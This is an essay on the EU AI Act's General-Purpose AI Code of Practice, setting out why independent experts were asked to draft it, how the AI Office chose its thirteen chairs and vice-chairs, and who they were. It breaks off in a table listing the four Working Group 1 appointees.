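# How the chairs of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice were selected, and who they were

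## The Code of Practice and the work its chairs were appointed to do

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of voluntary commitments that AI developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It is the main compliance tool for the world's largest AI developers, and OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon have all signed it. Thirteen people from outside the EU institutions led the drafting. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, chose five chairs and eight vice-chairs from the academics and other independent experts who had answered an open call in summer 2024. It did not pay them. Their names became public on 30 September 2024, the same day as the Commission's press release on the project's first online meeting, *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose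 AI Code of Practice* (2024). Because the chairs and vice-chairs shared the work, "the chairs" here refers to all thirteen.

### What the AI Act requires of model providers

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024. Part of it places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into other companies' products. Large models that generate text or images are typical examples. A provider is the company or other body that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market.

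Article 53 sets out the duties that apply to every provider. The European AI Office summarised them in its *Call for Expression of Interest* of 30 July 2024, through which the chairs applied. A provider must keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the authorities on request. It must also give certain information to the companies that build on its model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers that release a model openly and free of charge, and publish its parameters, are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

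The Act uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, such as risks to public health, public security or fundamental rights. A model is presumed to pose such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate other models with equivalent capabilities or impact. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate the risks, protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, and report serious incidents. In August 2025, Farrell and Emborg, policy specialists at Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute, cited an estimate that 11 providers worldwide had models above the threshold.

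The Act sets out these obligations in little detail. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, describes them as high-level obligations that companies can meet by different technical means. For example, the Act requires a copyright policy but leaves its contents open. The finished Code has five measures on copyright, and under one of them signatories commit to using web crawlers (programs that collect pages from the internet) that obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner states what crawlers may not fetch. Drafting the Code meant making many decisions at this level of detail.

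### Article 56 and the weight of a voluntary code

Article 56 is the Code's legal basis. It requires the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" codes of practice at EU level, according to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 56* page. The AI Office and the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, must aim for codes that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, have specific objectives, and take account of the interests of everyone concerned, including people affected by AI.

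Article 56(3) sets out two tiers of participation. The AI Office may invite providers and national authorities "to participate in the drawing-up", while civil society organisations, industry, academia and other stakeholders, including independent experts, "may support the process". The article does not mention chairs. The AI Office created that role in its call and largely reversed the tiers, with independent experts doing the drafting and providers commenting, though with privileged status. The office may have had practical reasons for using outsiders, but Article 56 did not require it to.

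Providers do not have to sign the Code, but the duties in Articles 53 and 55 still bind them, and they must be able to show that they meet those duties. Under the Act, they will eventually be able to do so by following a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply. No standard existed for general-purpose models when the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. Farrell and Emborg noted that month that the Commission had yet to draft even the request for one, and they expected no standard before August 2027. Until one arrives, providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, although this is a little weaker than a legal presumption.

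Under Commission guidelines that Farrell and Emborg summarise, the Commission mainly checks whether a signatory keeps to the Code, and it may count the signatory's commitments in the signatory's favour when setting a fine. A provider that does not sign must prove compliance by other adequate means and can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog.

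Most large Western developers seem to have decided that signing was the better option. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as full signatories. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign in 2025 and was still not on the list.

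### The four working groups

The AI Office organised the drafting around a plenary, a body of nearly 1,000 admitted participants from AI companies, other industry, civil society, rightsholders' organisations and academia. It divided the plenary into four working groups, each under its own chairs and vice-chairs:

1. Transparency and copyright-related rules. This group dealt with the documentation that providers owe to the AI Office and to companies downstream, with copyright policies and with the public summary of training content.
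2. Risk identification and assessment for systemic risks. Its subject was a taxonomy of the risks, and the technical methods for assessing them, such as model evaluation and adversarial testing.
3. Risk mitigation for systemic risks. This meant technical safeguards, including cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.
4. Internal risk management and governance. Here the matter was how a provider organises itself to manage risk, including how it tracks, documents and reports serious incidents.

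Participants could join as many groups as they liked, although an organisation could send only one representative to each. All meetings took place online.

Only Working Group 1, which had two co-chairs and two vice-chairs, handled duties that every provider has. The remaining nine appointees, three to a group, worked on systemic risk, which is a lot of drafting capacity for rules that applied to about eleven companies. The finished Code also focuses mostly on systemic risk. Of the twelve commitments Farrell and Emborg count in it, ten are in the Safety and Security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, and the Transparency and Copyright chapters have one each.

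### What the chairs did

In the call, the AI Office described the chairs' main task as synthesising submissions from plenary participants, moderating the working groups' discussions and ensuring that the drafting was good and efficient. It said the role might also include setting agendas, scheduling and running discussions, taking part in separate workshops, monitoring progress and reporting regularly. It also planned to give one chair a central coordinating role, so that the four groups' drafts would form a coherent text. Contractors, including the French consultancy Wavestone, provided support.

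Before the chairs started, the AI Office had run a public consultation that drew almost 430 submissions, and the first draft was based on these. The chairs shared the draft with the plenary, participants commented in the working-group meetings or in writing within two weeks, and the chairs worked the comments into the next version. The plan was for three such rounds. Farrell and Emborg call the chairs the "pen holders" of the process, and the Commission likewise presented the successive drafts as the work of independent experts.

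As the Code's main addressees, providers met the chairs in dedicated workshops alongside each drafting round, as well as sitting in the plenary. The AI Office announced the first workshop in the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024). It was set for 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out. The AI Office promised to keep minutes of the workshops and share them with the whole plenary. Civil society organisations also had a separate workshop, though Farrell and Emborg mention only one. The chairs also answered to public bodies during the process. The timeline in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an overview from March 2025, includes meetings with a subgroup of the AI Board and an invitation to the European Parliament.

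Synthesising the submissions required the chairs to choose between conflicting demands. The AI Office wanted a final text that would reflect the submissions "as far as possible" while implementing the law convincingly. On copyright, according to Marcelin and Apraxine, rightsholders wanted strict technical measures on the use of protected works for training, while providers wanted more freedom. The law was uncertain enough that the Code could have accommodated either approach. The wording the chairs chose could affect a company's compliance costs or a publisher's control over its archive. This is the main reason it matters who they were, and why the AI Office made independence a selection criterion alongside expertise and the ability to do the job.

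### What the chairs did not decide

The chairs had no say in whether the Code would be accepted. Under Article 56 as it stood during the drafting, the AI Office and the AI Board had to assess whether the Code covered the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and publish their assessment. The Commission could also approve the Code by an implementing act, a binding decision that a committee of member-state experts can block. Approval would have given the Code "general validity" within the Union, though Farrell and Emborg still found the legal consequences of that phrase unclear in August 2025. If the Code was late or inadequate, the Commission could write its own common rules instead.

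The chairs also did not control all of the content. Working Group 2 was to develop its risk taxonomy from a proposal by the AI Office. The office alone was responsible for the template for the public summary of training data, a point of contention between rightsholders and developers. The European Commission said it was working on the template in parallel to the Code and independently of it.

On paper, then, the chairs proposed and public authorities disposed. I would not

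 lean too heavily on that division, though. The assessment came at the very end, on a finished text: the AI Office and the Board published their findings on 1 August 2025, one day before the providers' duties began to apply. Both found the Code adequate. Rejecting it at that point would have left providers with new legal duties and no agreed way of showing that they met them, so the power to refuse was real but expensive to use. The AI Office had also been present from the start. The Commission's overview describes its part as facilitating the drafting, coordinating discussions and documenting the outcomes, which leaves open how far its staff influenced the wording. Nor was the office a detached judge, since it had appointed the chairs itself, and under the Act a reference to the AI Office is a reference to the Commission. The Board was the only separate check.

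An amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 (text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) now assigns the assessment of codes to the Commission, which must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The new paragraph no longer contains the power to grant general validity.

### From first draft to publication

The AI Office published the first draft on 14 November 2024, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The chairs' names had come out about six and a half weeks earlier. The second draft followed on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025, two weeks late. The office had planned to present the final version in April, and Article 56 set a deadline of 2 May 2025. The chairs missed both dates and presented the final text at a closing plenary on 3 July. On 10 July 2025, almost ten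 weeks after the legal deadline, the European Commission announced in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) that it had received the Code.

The Code was in active use by late 2026. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers from these requests that the office expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters another way. On 28 October the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which gives guidance on the Code's commitment concerning who inside a company answers for systemic risk.

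## Why outside experts were asked to draft

The AI Office had to decide who would write the Code before it could look for chairs. Article 56 of the AI Act left this open, as did Recital 116, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles. The recital covers only inviting providers and consulting others. The possible authors were independent experts, a European standards body, the providers, the Commission's own officials and a hired consultancy.

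### The other possible authors

Standards bodies supply the technical detail for most of the AI Act. Industry experts do most of this work, with a smaller number of people from civil society and trade unions. The procedure is well established, and its results carry more legal weight than a code. Laura Caroli of CSIS gives two reasons why EU lawmakers nevertheless chose a code for general-purpose models. The duties for these models were to apply twelve months after the Act entered into force, and standardisation takes much longer. There was also little settled practice to standardise, because AI safety was a young field and risk management systems were not yet common among providers. The choice of a code ruled out the standards bodies as drafters before the AI Office began work.

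The providers had a good claim, since Article 56 gives them a stronger role in the process than other stakeholders. *The AIA Code of Practice* (Padova and Thess, 2024) argues for giving them more weight. Two lawyers at Wilson Sonsini wrote it for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. It argues that the few companies that build these models know best which rules would work in practice, and that they are the ones that must comply. The Commission had also negotiated directly with companies before, agreeing a code on illegal hate speech with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube in 2016.

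Providers drafting their own code would have a strong incentive to set duties they already meet. Industry codes can also be slow, and the AI Office had only nine months. Padova and Thess count just two transnational and six national codes of conduct approved in the six years after the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entered into force. Some legal observers link this to high costs and a burdensome approval process.

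Even Padova and Thess wanted the AI Office to lead the drafting, with the providers closely involved, rather than have the providers draft alone. There were good reasons for the office to lead. It had a mandate in the Act, it would later enforce the rules, and it belongs to a Commission that answers to the European Parliament. But its capacity was limited. By Padova and Thess's account, in August 2024 the office was about three months old and had yet to recruit a substantial portion of its planned 140 staff. They also doubted that it had enough expertise yet to spell out the details of compliance.

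A second difficulty was that a code drafted by officials would have looked much like the common rules that the Commission could impose if the Code failed, except that companies would have been asked to adopt it voluntarily. The office was capable of drafting, though, since it wrote the template for the training-data summary itself.

A consultancy could have supplied staff and project management at short notice. But consultancies have other clients, some of which may sell AI or depend on it. In June 2025, Euronews (2025) reported that the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl were taking a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The groups alleged that the consultancies hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. A firm that had written the text itself would have been far more exposed to that charge.

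### The change of course in July 2024

Early press reports suggested that the Commission was leaning towards a mixture of providers and consultants. Euractiv's *Inside the EU Commission's rush to build codes of practice* put providers "in the driver's seat" of the drafting. A Euractiv podcast, summarised in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Will European Commission let AI providers write their own rules?*, described a plan for a consulting firm to draft the code with heavy involvement from AI providers. Civil society groups worried that this would amount to self-regulation. On 2 July, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models*, for the regulatory news service MLex, that external consultants would manage the process in support of the AI Office. These reports disagree about who would write the text, and the Commission may not yet have decided.

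Seven members of the European Parliament (MEPs) then wrote to the Commission. They came from the left, the liberals and the centre-right, according to the Dutch trade magazine Computable. Several had negotiated the AI Act, including Kim van Sparrentak of the Dutch party GroenLinks. *EU Digital Policy Update*, a newsletter from the consultancy Publyon, named two more signatories that July: Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had jointly steered the Act through Parliament, and Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat. The signatories did not publish the letter, so its contents are known from press reports.

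The fullest of these is ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024), published on 11 July. The MEPs were concerned that the Commission meant to "initially involve only interested providers", which could let those companies define the practices "on their own terms". They called this a "unilateral approach" and argued that it could make the Code lose its influence outside Europe. They also said that letting dominant companies shape the process alone would produce a "restricted and short-sighted perspective". They asked for a process that included other companies, civil society and academia. Computable adds that they wanted civil society involved from the start.

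The Commission's answer was public by the same day. Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, replied that participation would be based on an open call to model providers, civil society, academia, industry and copyright holders, according to *EU’s AI Office to make open call for help* (Bertuzzi, 2024). MLex understood that the call might come the following week; it came on 30 July.

In an analysis of the first draft, Caroli wrote that the AI Office was "initially oriented towards a process behind closed doors" and chose a more inclusive one after substantial public and political pressure. The dates fit her account, since only nine days separate the MLex report on the consultants from the news of Breton's promise. It is less certain how closed the first plan was. The MEPs wrote that only providers would be involved "initially", and Publyon cites a Euractiv report that the office planned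 to consult civil society organisations. The original plan may have been to involve the others later and with less influence, rather than to exclude them.

Pressure from Parliament also explains the open plenary better than it explains the independent chairs. In the press reports, the MEPs ask for more participants but don't mention who should draft the code. Caroli treats the appointment of independent experts as the furthest step in the same effort to open up the process, and she may be right. The office probably had a practical reason too. It had promised publishers, AI companies and campaign groups a say, so it needed someone to turn their conflicting comments into one text, and none of these groups would have trusted another to do it.

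The Commission's own documents do not settle why outside experts were asked to draft the Code. In the call, the European AI Office presented repeated drafting rounds as a way "to foster an inclusive and transparent approach". It wanted chairs with expertise because they would have to synthesise highly technical submissions, but it did not explain why they should come from outside the Commission. It restricted contractors to logistical and administrative work, such as consolidating comments, a much smaller role than was reported four weeks earlier. The European Commission's *Commission launches consultation on the Code of Practice for general-purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a press release issued on the same day as the call, invited views that would feed into "the Commission's upcoming draft". That phrase could be loose wording, or it could be left over from a plan for the Commission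 to write the Code itself.

### The disinformation code as a model

Kai Zenner and Cornelia Kutterer give a more specific explanation for the chairs in *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation*, an opinion piece published shortly before the appointments. Zenner runs the office of Axel Voss, one of the MEPs who signed the letter, and Kutterer is managing director of the consultancy Considerati. In their account, codes of practice entered the AI Act as a compromise between France, Germany and Italy, which feared that early regulation would hold back European start-ups, and Parliament, which wanted a comprehensive legal framework for these models. They write that Breton in particular suggested codes, borrowing the idea from the EU's 2022 Code of Practice on Disinformation, and that the AI Office then used the experience with that code as a blueprint.

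Representatives of online platforms, other technology companies and the advertising industry designed and agreed the first version of the disinformation code among themselves in 2018. Critics of such codes say that companies commit only to the minimum and do too little, too late. Zenner and Kutterer report that many who audited the 2018 version had the same impression. After a stern review, the Commission's disinformation team pushed the companies to do better and brought in civil society. It also "strong-armed" the participants into appointing an independent academic to chair the revision. The strengthened code came out in June 2022.

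Padova and Thess give a milder account. They cite a 2020 study for the Commission which found that the first code had "produced positive results", and they describe the academic, a university professor, as a "broker" who helped to facilitate the design. The two accounts are compatible, since a code can do some good and still require too little of its signatories. The chairs of the AI code had a different role from a broker, who helps parties agree on a text that remains theirs. The chairs wrote the text themselves, and the call gave the providers no vote on it, though providers could say at the closing plenary whether they expected to use it.

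The AI Office therefore adopted the disinformation code's use of an independent chair, but not its practice of having signatories write the text. It also appointed the chairs itself, whereas the participants had appointed the chair for the disinformation code, however reluctantly. Padova and Thess add that no provision comparable to Article 56 governed the drafting of that code, so in their view its use of a professor could not simply be carried over to a process that the legislature had entrusted to the AI Office.

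The precedent is fairly weak evidence that independent chairs produce better codes. The revision of the disinformation code combined a new chair with pressure from the Commission and the arrival of civil society, and neither account separates their effects. The precedent does give a reason to distrust a text that companies draft alone. This counted against the plan reported in early July, but it would also have supported letting officials draft.

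### Objections to expert drafting

Padova and Thess raised the accountability problem before anyone had been appointed. They wrote that giving crucial tasks to outside third parties needed "additional considerations" because such people are "neither directly accountable nor mandated under the AI Act". The objection is serious, because the chairs were to decide what a multi-billion-euro industry should do to comply with a law, though they were not elected and no parliament could dismiss them. It is mainly an argument for having officials draft the code. It is weaker as an argument for the alternatives actually under discussion in early July, since AI companies and consultants do not answer to voters either.

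The authorities' power to reject the final text is only a partial answer, given the drawbacks of using it. Oversight during the drafting mattered more, and industry soon asked for it. After the first draft appeared, CCIA's blog Project DisCo called on the AI Board and MEPs to weigh in urgently. A few months earlier, MEPs had intervened because they thought industry would have too much influence.

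The other worry was that companies might not sign a text they had not written. Padova and Thess warned that providers could stay away and rely on in-house compliance if they disliked the Code's content or how it was drafted. This mostly did not happen. Google's Kent Walker committed the company to signing while warning that the Code risked slowing AI development in Europe. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) suggests that many companies preferred signing to the risk of non-compliance or damage to their reputation. Legal pressure seems to have made up for any commitment companies would have felt to a text they had written themselves. Meta did refuse, but its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, objected to the Code's "over-reach", and the company would presumably also have refused a stricter text written by the Commission's own staff.

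Other critics argue that independent drafting did too little to limit the companies' influence. An investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reported in Euronews (Kroet, 2025), concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the process and had weakened the rules. The two groups, which campaign against corporate lobbying, relied on interviews and lobby papers. These are better evidence of access and pressure than of which sentences changed as a result. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) raised a similar concern in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, writing that the Commission gave a small number of leading US companies privileged access near the end of the drafting.

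Model providers made up only 4 percent of participants at the first plenary, while academics and individual experts made up more than two-thirds. But Caroli expected the most relevant exchanges to take place in the separate workshops for providers. Zenner and Kutterer expected companies to dominate the drafting because of those workshops. They did not object to the design on those grounds, and considered the chairs' independence crucial to keeping the process credible and balanced.

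## From open call to appointment: the procedure and the criteria

The AI Office published the call for chairs on 30 July 2024 and closed applications 26 days later, on 25 August. It then took 36 days to choose the chairs, in time for the kick-off plenary on 30 September. By then, more than a fifth of the time between the AI Act's entry into force and the legal deadline for the Code had passed.

### Who could apply, and with what

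The European AI Office used the same online form for the plenary and the chairs' posts. Companies and campaign groups could apply for the plenary, but the chairs' posts were reserved for individuals, either academics or "other independent experts". The Office did not define an independent expert or set a minimum degree, rank or length of career, so doctoral students could apply.

Applicants for chair did not need any connection to the EU, and neither did academics and other experts who only wanted to join the plenary. The office had stricter rules for companies and campaign groups. AI companies had to operate in the EU already or show genuine steps towards doing so, such as moves to appoint a legal representative there. Civil society and rightsholders' organisations had to be present in the EU and represent a wider group. Every organisation also had to be in the Transparency Register, the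 EU's public database of lobbyists.

The office justified the restrictions on organisations by citing the Act's purpose, which is to regulate the EU's internal market. It did not explain why it exempted experts. It probably did so because many leading AI safety specialists work outside the EU, as Zenner and Kutterer pointed out at the time.

Candidates for chair also had to send a CV and a declaration of any direct or indirect interests connected with the drafting. The office reserved the right to publish both documents for those it appointed. The call does not mention references, a statement of motivation or a writing sample, which is a little surprising since the job was largely drafting. The form may have required more.

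The application period fell almost entirely in August, when much of Brussels is on holiday, which probably favoured people already following the AI Office's work. Still, news of the call must have spread fairly well, because the European Commission says the nearly 1,000 plenary participants were the eligible respondents to it.

### The three criteria

The AI Office named three selection criteria in the call (expertise, ability to do the job and independence) and gave examples of the evidence it would accept for the first two.

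To meet the expertise criterion, candidates for chair had to know the topics of any one of the four working groups. They could show this through professional experience, publications, academic qualifications, faculty posts, research projects, participation in research programmes, awards "or similar". The office gave nearly the same list for experts who only wanted to sit in the plenary. For chairs it added only professional experience, which helped people who had built or tested AI systems without publishing much. Anyone who qualified for the plenary as an expert had therefore more or less met the expertise criterion for chair. The criterion could have narrowed the field only if the office ranked candidates by how much expertise they had, and the office did not explain in the call how it would do that.

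For the second criterion, ability to fulfil the role, the office wanted people who could run a complicated process with many parties. It suggested experience of similar work, such as synthesising comments from a variety of stakeholders, moderating large discussions, monitoring progress or reporting regularly. Candidates also had to be available every week, and for intensive periods of work, from September 2024 to April 2025. It was hard to meet both demands, because people who have chaired large committees tend to be senior, and senior people are less likely to have time for eight months of unpaid work. Having several vice-chairs in a group was one way round this, because a well-known chair could share the work with people who had more time.

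Independence meant having no financial or other interest that could affect a candidate's "independence, impartiality and objectivity". Candidates also had to pledge to act in the public interest. As evidence, the call required only their own declarations.

The office also worded this criterion more strictly. Candidates "should" demonstrate expertise and ability, but they "must" have no compromising interest and "must" be available. Read literally, independence and availability were conditions of appointment, while candidates could have the other qualities to varying degrees. But the call sets no threshold for independence. For example, it does not specify how long ago a candidate must have left an AI company, or whether a research grant from one would count. The office therefore had a lot of discretion about whom to exclude.

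### Zenner and Kutterer's advice

In August 2024, before the office had announced its choice, Zenner and Kutterer publicly advised it to select by merit. To them, merit meant strong technical, socio-technical or governance expertise on general-purpose models, together with practical experience of running committees at European or international level. These requirements are close to the first two criteria in the call, but stricter on the second, for which the call accepted experience of any similar process.

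They also thought strong EU representation among the chairs was important, because the Code should focus on EU values, but they wanted a significant number of internationally renowned experts too. They expected well-known names to give the Code legitimacy and make it easier for companies from outside the EU to accept it. The point about non-EU companies is fairly persuasive, since most of the largest providers are American and none of them had to sign.

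These aims compete when the number of posts is limited. Zenner and Kutterer seem to have expected nine appointees, so each famous name from North America would have taken a sizeable share of the places. They admitted that the choice would be hard and listed factors the office had to balance, including professional backgrounds, candidates' interests and the EU's "typical considerations for country and gender diversity". The call mentions neither country nor gender as a criterion, but these two insiders assumed that both would count.

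Both had a professional interest in AI policy. Zenner had taken part in the AI Act negotiations at technical level for his employer, Axel Voss. Kutterer worked as a consultant, advised SaferAI, an AI risk organisation, and did research at a university AI institute. They disclosed these roles with the article, and their advice was too general to favour any obvious candidate.

### The MEPs' question and the possible delay

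Zenner and Kutterer expected the appointments in mid-September. On 24 September, six days before the kick-off plenary, the Commission had still not announced any. That day, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs* that three MEPs were questioning how the Commission was making the appointments.

According to Kroet's *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code*, the three were Voss, Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens and Svenja Hahn, a German liberal. They had sent the Commission a question for written answer, asking how it was selecting the chairs and how the chairs could deliver an adequate Code in the short time available.

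The same three MEPs had already asked that year about the choice of the AI Office's director (Van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss, 2024, *Selection procedure for and profile of the director*). They wanted an international expert with a proven track record and a trusted reputation. Their question about the chairs therefore looks like part of a longer effort to get experts into these posts, rather than a reaction to a rumour about a particular candidate. It also should not count as an independent sign of concern alongside Zenner and Kutterer's article, since Zenner worked for one of the three MEPs.

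The Commission had not replied when it announced the names on 30 September, Kroet reported, and no later answer has come to light. The date of the question is unclear. The list *Written questions of Svenja HAHN* on Parltrack, a website that follows the European Parliament's work, dates a question on the appointment of the chairs and vice-chairs to 5 December 2024. Parliament may have taken more than two months to register the September question, or Hahn may have asked a second one. By December an answer could only have explained the selection after the fact, because the chairs had published their first draft three weeks earlier. It would still have been useful, since the Commission has otherwise said very little about how it chose them.

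Bertuzzi also wrote that, as MLex understood it, a change in the Commission's leadership "might have disrupted" the appointments. He probably meant the resignation on 16 September of Thierry Breton, the commissioner who had promised the open call in July. The dates are compatible with some disruption. The AI Office had told candidates in the call to expect regular meetings from September, but the Commission's announcement gave October as the start of the chairs' discussions.

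But any delay was short, and a new office that was still recruiting could easily have needed two extra weeks given its other work. In the same 36 days it also had to check who was eligible for the plenary. It was also preparing the first results of the public consultation, which it presented at the kick-off, according to the European Commission. The kick-off took place in September, as the call had promised, though on the last day of the month. MLex's report is hedged and no other source confirms it, so it is weak evidence that politics delayed the choice.

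The names came out on the day of the kick-off plenary, so participants had no chance to comment on the chairs before the work began, though the AI Office had not promised them that chance.

### Geography and gender as added criteria

The European Commission published the chairs' names under the title *Meet the Chairs leading the development of the first General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. IEU Monitoring (2024), a news site, reprinted the announcement in full. Only one sentence of the announcement covers how the AI Office chose the chairs: the selection criteria "prioritised expertise, independence, and ensuring geographical diversity and gender balance". The call does not list geographical diversity or gender balance among its criteria.

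In March 2025, the chairs wrote in the opening statement of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the AI Office had selected them for their expertise, experience and independence, and "to ensure gender and geographic diversity" (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and ten colleagues, 2025).

| Criterion | Call, July 2024 | Announcement, September 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
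| Expertise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to do the job | Yes | Not mentioned | "Experience" |
| Independence | Yes | Yes | Yes, "including absence of financial interests" |
| Geographical diversity | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Gender | Not mentioned | "Gender balance" | "Gender ... diversity" |

Two sections of the call differ on whether the AI Office could consider geography and gender in addition to expertise, ability and independence. In section 4.2, on selecting the chairs, the office wrote that the criteria "include" those three, which leaves the list open. In section 3.2, which describes the role, it wrote that it would select people "based on" the three, without suggesting that anything else would count. Section 4.2 probably deserves more weight because it sets out the selection rules and explains each criterion in detail. On that reading, the office was free to consider geography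 and gender, but even a candidate who read the whole call carefully could not have known that it would.

People who knew the EU institutions would hardly have been surprised, as Zenner and Kutterer's remark shows. The omission mattered more for outsiders, including the foreign experts the office hoped to attract. If the call had mentioned gender balance and geographical spread, more women might have applied, or more people from member states with few prominent AI researchers. The effect may have been small, but the office could easily have mentioned the two aims.

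These criteria warrant different treatment from the other three because diversity is a property of a group, whereas an official can judge a candidate's expertise from a single CV. The chairs make a similar distinction in the third draft, where they separate the qualities for which the office selected them from the diversity it wanted to ensure. The office may have drawn up a shortlist on merit and then used gender and nationality to choose among people of similar quality, or it may have given them more weight than that. The Commission's announcement puts all four considerations on the same level, and the chairs had no part in the decision they were describing.

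"Geographical diversity" is also vague. It could mean a spread across EU member states or a mix of Europeans and others, and it could refer to citizenship or place of work. The Commission printed one or two countries after each name, which do not always match where the person works. For example, it listed Céline Castets-Renard under France, although she is a professor at the University of Ottawa. This suggests that the office meant nationality, though it did not say so in the announcement.

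The call has a separate entry for ability to do the job, but the announcement does not mention it. The office is unlikely to have ignored it. The Commission wrote only that the criteria "prioritised" the four it named, so it may have used others, and the chairs' "experience" partly overlaps with their ability to do the job.

### The coordinating chair

The AI Office mentioned the central coordinating chair in three places in the call. This person was to consolidate the four groups' drafts, working closely with the office. Zenner and Kutterer imagined a "ninth chair", presumably in addition to a chair and vice-chair for each group.

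The office appointed five chairs for four groups, but none of them had the title of coordinator. The extra chair was in Working Group 1, where Nuria Oliver led on transparency and Alexander Peukert on copyright. The announcement and the third draft both list each of the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs in only one working group. All thirteen presented the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* jointly, and in its questions and answers on the final Code the European Commission wrote simply that thirteen independent experts led the drafting. One of them may have coordinated the others informally. A formal appointment would probably have been mentioned in at least one of these documents, so the office seems to have dropped the idea of a coordinator, and it did not explain why.

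The chairs wrote in the third draft that the four groups were working in close collaboration. The AI Office had said in the call that it and its contractors would work with the chairs to ensure consistency, and the Commission later listed coordinating the discussions among the office's tasks. Most likely, the chairs and the office's staff shared the work of coordinating the groups.

That would have shifted some influence from the experts to the officials. A coordinating chair would have been an outsider who could see the whole text and had the authority to reconcile its parts. Without one, the office's staff were better placed to settle differences between the groups. This is a guess, because there is no public account of who merged the drafts. The chairs admitted in March 2025 that the third draft still lacked the clarity and coherence they expected of the final version, but that could be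 said of almost any third draft.

### What is missing from the public account

The most important missing figure is the number of applicants, which does not appear in the call, the announcement or the Commission's later pages on the Code. The closest thing to an estimate is Zenner and Kutterer's statement that "numerous esteemed international experts" had expressed interest. Several hundred academics and individual experts joined the plenary, and any of them could in principle have volunteered as chair through the same form. If 300 did, the office appointed about one in 23. If only 30 did, it appointed nearly half of them, and the decision to apply would have affected the result much more than the published criteria.

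The assessors are also unknown. The AI Office wrote only that it would make the selection itself, and named no panel, responsible official or outside adviser. This matters because of the doubts about the office's own expertise. Judging whether someone is a leading specialist in, say, model evaluation takes some of the same knowledge as writing the Code.

The office did not publish weights for its criteria either. It must have had to choose between strong researchers who had never run a large consultation and experienced chairs who knew less about the technology. The word "prioritised" in the announcement suggests that some criteria counted for more than others, but it applies to all four criteria in the sentence. Neither the call nor the announcement mentions interviews. Thirty-six days would have left time for short ones, at least with a few finalists, but the office could equally have decided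 from the CVs and declarations alone.

There is no mention of a reserve list or of what the office would do if a chair resigned. The thirteen people the Commission announced in September 2024 all put their names to the third draft in March 2025, so the office had not needed a replacement by then.

The AI Office showed plenary participants a presentation on the "applications and selection process" at the start of the drafting, according to the researcher Mateus Carvalho. In early December 2025 he asked the Commission for this and other papers on the drafting through AsktheEU, a website for requesting documents from EU institutions. The Commission asked him in February 2026 to narrow his request to 15 documents. He objected that this was too few for his research, and the Commission later sent him 17 attachments in three messages. Carvalho was studying the participants and left the chairs out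 of his request for lists of names, so the presentation may deal only with admission to the plenary.

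## The thirteen appointees: professions, disciplines and career stage

The AI Office published little about how it weighed its criteria, so the people it chose are the best evidence of what it wanted. The table draws on the short biographies that the European Commission published on 30 September 2024. Two universities have also confirmed the copyright appointments. The University of Ottawa announced Céline Castets-Renard's role as vice-chair, and Goethe University Frankfurt's *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt* describes Alexander Peukert as joint head of the copyright work, alongside a legal scholar from Ottawa.

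| Name | Role | Working group | Post in September 2024 | Discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuria Oliver | Co-chair (transparency) | 1 | Director, ELLIS Alicante Foundation | Computer science |
| Alexander Peukert | Co-chair (copyright) | 1 | Professor of civil, commercial and information law, Goethe University Frankfurt | Law |
| Rishi Bommasani | Vice-chair (transparency) | 1 | Society lead, Center for Research on Foundation Models, Stanford University | AI governance |
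| Céline Castets-Renard | Vice-chair (copyright) | 1 | Professor of law, University of Ottawa | Law |
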